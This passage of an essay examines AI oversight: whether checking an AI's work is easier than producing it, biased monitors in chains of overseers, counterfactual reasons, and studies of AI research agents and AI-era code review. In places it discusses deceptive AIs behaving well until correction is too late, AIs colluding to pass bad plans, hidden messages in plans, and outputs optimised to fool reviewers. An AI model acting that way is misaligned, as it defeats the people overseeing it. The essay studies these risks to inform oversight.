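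| | Monitor can only approve or reject | Monitor can limit the strong AI's choices | Monitor can set the strong AI's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI aims 0.4 too high, monitor is unbiased | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Strong AI aims 0.1 too high, monitor prefers 0.3 too high | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.090 |

More power makes an unbiased monitor more useful, but a biased monitor uses it to make the strong AI share its bias, and the result is nine times worse than if the monitor could only approve or reject. Bergemann and colleagues also describe a remedy in which people choose the list of rewards that the monitor can pick from. They claim that with the right list, the monitor will always pick a reward that leads to the right answer, even if nobody knows its bias. This is encouraging for chains of overseers, but the result comes from a very simple model in which the monitor knows the strong AI's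 goals exactly.

### Saying what would have changed the decision

An overseer may also learn to approve whatever the overseer above it would approve. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an AI rewarded for approval learns about its supervisor rather than the task, and that in a chain of overseers the resulting errors build up unnoticed. Each overseer has to trust the verdict passed on by the one before it.

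Lumbroso proposes that an AI record, with every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. Suppose a programming agent finds two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. The supervisor might learn nothing from this, even if it is true. If the agent adds that the older version relies on a service that no longer exists, anyone can check whether the service exists. They can also restore the service, run the agent again and see whether it now keeps the older file. Lumbroso tests the record by whether a second reader can use it to predict what the agent will do when something changes.

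A reason like this can pass through many overseers without losing its value, because any of them can examine it. Lumbroso distinguishes reasons that a third party can read, those they can also challenge, and those they can check against what the AI does. When AIs built a mobile app for him, he could check whether it did what he wanted. He could also read and question their reasons for how they wrote the code, but only someone who knew the programming language could check those reasons.

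His evidence comes from his own projects, which he presents as illustrations, without comparison cases. He also describes what can happen when reasons are not recorded. Judges in Virginia saw the same risk scores for defendants but departed from them in racially patterned ways. Nobody could examine the reasons for each decision, and researchers found the pattern only later, by analysing many cases together.

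The test is more practical than asking what the owner would have thought after a different ad, since people can rerun an AI with one fact changed but can't rerun a person. An AI can still invent a condition, but an invented one may fail the test. The SmartVault's AI might say that it would have rejected its plan if the plan removed the diamond. To test this, the owner needs a plan that she knows removes the diamond and still produces a good video. She can stage thefts that she understands, but if the AI rejects all of them, she has learned little about whether it would reject a theft that nobody could have thought of.

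## Is checking an AI's work easier than doing it?

The SmartVault's owner can't invent every possible theft to test her AI. But people can sometimes recognise a flaw they could never have found on their own, and many AI researchers hope that judging an AI's work will take much less skill and time than producing it. They often put this as "verification is easier than generation".

People use the slogan that checking is easier than producing to make two different claims. One is that checking takes less effort than producing. The other is that checking is easy, meaning that the people who have to check can do it reliably with the time and knowledge they have. Suppose a team would need 50 years to write some security software, and five years to check a version that an AI wrote in a day. Checking would take the team a tenth as long as writing the software by hand, but that is still too long for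 a customer who needs it within a week.

In theoretical computer science, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* proves a precise version of the belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone supplies. It also proves a form of Rice's theorem for both tasks, which means, roughly, that no program can do either task perfectly in every case.

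### A program that stops

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people get the idea from problems like sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Such problems belong to a class that computer scientists call NP. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier in general.

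One counterexample to the idea that checking is easier than doing is a request for a program that eventually stops. A program that prints "hello" and ends is easy to write, but no program can correctly decide, for every program it might be given, whether that program stops. This is known as the halting problem.

Commenters objected that this compares the easiest program to write with the hardest one to check. If a program has no loops and never calls itself, anyone can see that it stops. If a program is too tangled to judge, the customer can send it back. One commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for more sand.

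Others pointed out that the producer can supply evidence. For example, multiplying two primes, such as 7 and 11, gives a semiprime, 77. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but a customer who sees only the result has no practical way to show that it is a semiprime. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the customer can multiply them and test that each is prime.

Both remedies depend on the customer noticing that something is unclear. Another comment in the thread points out that a dishonest producer will look for work that seems clear but is wrong.

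### The refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, from June 2024, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to this question. He thinks Christiano expects delegation to work because Christiano believes checking is generally easy. Wentworth considers things in his own house, such as the keyboard, the carpet and the refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, the makers have little reason to fix them.

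He expects AI-written alignment research to be bad in the same way, because the people who order it won't know what to look for. He still thinks there is a significant chance that handing most of this research to AI will succeed.

Someone who shares much of Christiano's view replied that Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is easy, when the slogan is only that checking is easier than doing the work. On this view, hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than finding them. If finding the flaws takes 40 hours and building a better refrigerator takes 4,000, people should keep buying refrigerators.

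This is a good defence of the slogan, but knowing that checking is easier than producing only helps people decide who should do a piece of work. To decide whether to rely on the result, they need to know whether checking it is easy. A family that needs cold milk is better off with a mediocre refrigerator than with none. But someone deciding whether to carry out an AI's plan can also choose not to, and the fact that she would have written a worse plan herself gives her little reason to go ahead.

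The same commenter argued that people will have to delegate alignment research anyway if AI improves gradually. Once AIs are twice as capable as people, someone has to align the ones that are four times as capable. If the existing AIs are trustworthy, they will do this better than people could. If they aren't, people have already failed, and more research by humans alone probably won't help much. This argument takes the pace of AI progress as given, and the commenter accepted that the difficulty of checking matters when deciding whether to slow AI down.

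### One flaw or none

Confirming that a flaw exists is often much easier than confirming that there are none. A commenter on the halting example applied this to software, where a defender has to search everywhere for a security hole that an attacker can hide in one place. But once someone points to a hole, others can usually see it, and a sceptic can ask that person to break in through it.

The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write programs that look innocent but misbehave. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Debate and AI critics also rely on flaws being easier to recognise than to find.

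The reply was that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. For example, a jury may sometimes be unable to follow a lawyer who correctly exposes a fault in the other side's case. The commenter answered that researchers can look for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and that in software a critic can prove a security flaw is real by exploiting it. Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with, because the critic may not be able to find the flaw at all.

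Confirming flaws one at a time also doesn't show when to stop. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an AI critic has a 90 per cent chance of being able to spot each one, independently of the others. People fix everything it reports and run it again until it reports nothing. The chance that the program is now free of flaws is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The program is far better than it was, which may be enough for a website owner. But if a single remaining flaw would be a disaster, a 65 per cent chance of having one is too high. Another commenter gave the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden message. Reading the plan doesn't prove that it has no hidden message, even if it has none.

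### Plans that use facts people don't know

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and something people can make safe by checking it first. He calls an action that powerful a "pivotal act". He reasons that if people can't already carry out such an act, the AI's plan for one must use something they don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. If people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plans, he argues, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

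The essay also uses the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not know why cold air would come out, because the machine relies on physics that nobody knew then. He could still check that it worked by feeling the cold air, without understanding the machine. It would be much harder to check that a leak wouldn't poison his family, since he might not know that this could happen.

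Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. Physicists who could never have invented general relativity can confirm that it explains what they observe. People can check a new computer chip by running programs on it. Christiano also thinks that someone who only wanted to convince people that a chip was useful would normally end up making a useful one, because a convincing fake is harder to make.

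His examples are mostly about whether something works, while Yudkowsky worries about what else it does. A chip could pass every ordinary test and still contain a circuit that leaks passwords when it receives a secret signal.

Yudkowsky asks too much when he says people must work out all the results of a plan. They could ask a narrow question, such as whether the plan will kill anyone, and accept evidence for the answer without knowing what else the plan will do. He gives good reasons to think they can't answer even that question by reading the plan, but his argument is weaker against other kinds of evidence, such as a proof or a debate. He also objects to using one AI to check another, because sufficiently advanced AIs could agree to let a bad plan through and share the gains.

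### AI-written alignment proposals

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed building an AI that is just good enough to help with alignment research. He finds it much easier to judge whether an idea is promising than to have a good one, and he asked what the best of a hundred or a million ideas from a future model would look like. He added that if people can't judge alignment proposals, they will also struggle to adopt the good ones that other people write.

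Choosing from a million ideas puts great pressure on the person choosing. Suppose that 100 of them are sound. A reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the sound ideas and only 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Ideas | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100 | 90 |
| Unsound | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Even though this reviewer is very good, fewer than one in a hundred of the ideas it accepts are sound. Reviewing more ideas wouldn't change that if the proportion of sound ones stayed the same.

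In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that only a minuscule fraction of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals would be good ones. One reply was that this is also true of documents written by people, so counting documents can't settle much. How the author arrived at the proposal matters more. Human researchers make honest mistakes, but they rarely search for the mistake reviewers are least likely to notice. Training a model to win reviewers' approval can amount to such a search, and in some of the experiments with human judges it made wrong answers more convincing.

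Leike doubted that people without AI help could avoid accepting bad proposals, though he wasn't certain that they would fail with the first useful systems. He worried less about them rejecting good ones, since the AI can always write more. He was more optimistic that people with AI help would be better at judging proposals than at writing them. He later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many important tasks, including alignment research.

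Critics gave examples of experts who took a long time to find a flaw, or never learned whether there was one. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before someone refuted it. Cryptographers widely consider the AES cipher secure, but nobody can prove that it is. One participant guessed that designing AES took about a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognise a good cipher. If that is roughly right, reviewing a cipher seems easy only if we ignore the years of research that made the reviewers competent. Christiano still thinks it is clearly easier to recognise a good cipher than to design one.

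### When a mistake is affordable

A commenter on the halting example suggested that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, the commenter argued, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The reply was that hardly anyone would then feel competent to write a paper either, and that a reasonable chance of catching a problem is enough for most delegation.

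How much is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that accepted work has a probability r of being bad. Good work brings a gain G and bad work causes a loss L. On average, people benefit from relying on it if

(1 − r) × G > r × L

Suppose a software update has a 5 per cent chance of being bad. If a good update is worth £1,000 and a bad one costs £5,000 to reverse, installing it gains £700 on average. If a bad update did £1 million of irreversible damage, that chance would have to be below about 0.1 per cent for installing it to be worthwhile on average. The same review can therefore be good enough for Bun, whose developers found and fixed 19 regressions, but not for a plan that people can carry out only once.

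People also need some way to find out that the work was bad. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, the worker who made the backup connector can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project. Alignment research may give people even less evidence of bad work, if a deceptive AI behaves well until it is too late to correct it.

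### Two papers and their expert judges

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for using the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers. They were unusually well qualified to do this because they had already studied the same questions.

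They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering but gave up on promising ideas after small tests. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

These experts evidently could recognise bad research, but they had already spent months on the same questions, and some of their skill in checking the work may have come from having done it themselves. They also knew that an AI had written the papers. The papers were plainly poor, and there was no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The experiment doesn't show whether the same experts would have caught a subtle flaw in a paper that looked excellent.

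The agents also had a separate AI review their drafts, and it saw only the finished paper. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they say they can't tell how accurate the reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

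Reviewing a research paper takes hours and writing one takes months, so reviewing is clearly easier. But when the conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. A decision that changes this often from one committee to another is weak evidence about the paper, even if some of the disagreement is about taste rather than errors.

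People don't have to judge an AI's ideas when a program can measure the results. In another 2026 project listed by Kirgis and colleagues, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A program scored their methods by how well the trained model performed, and the developers reported that the agents did better than humans in a limited comparison. This is encouraging for alignment problems where a program can score solutions well. But it doesn't test whether people can recognise a good method without a score, or notice when a high-scoring method fails in a way the program doesn't measure.

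### Reviewing at twice the speed

Checking work can be easier than doing it by hand and still take longer than an AI takes to produce it. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If AI cuts the writing to 20 minutes, the review takes three times as long as the writing, even though reviewing is no harder than before.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of code changes they merged each month. The company reached the target ten months later. By then, about 90 per cent of changes were labelled as written by AI.

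| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. These figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People reviewed more changes than before, but most of their extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

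The code didn't obviously get worse. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and there was no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss unnoticed faults, and they don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

The study also can't show how well anyone checked. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully or not at all, and nobody planted faults to see whether human or AI reviewers would catch them. The study does show that a company may respond to faster production by having people check a smaller share of the work, whether or not checking is easy.

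Something similar seems to be happening in open-source AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines between 54,000 and 162,000 merged code changes per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the changes that showed signs of AI use than of other changes, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on changes with no sign of AI, which suggests they were giving less attention to people's code as well.
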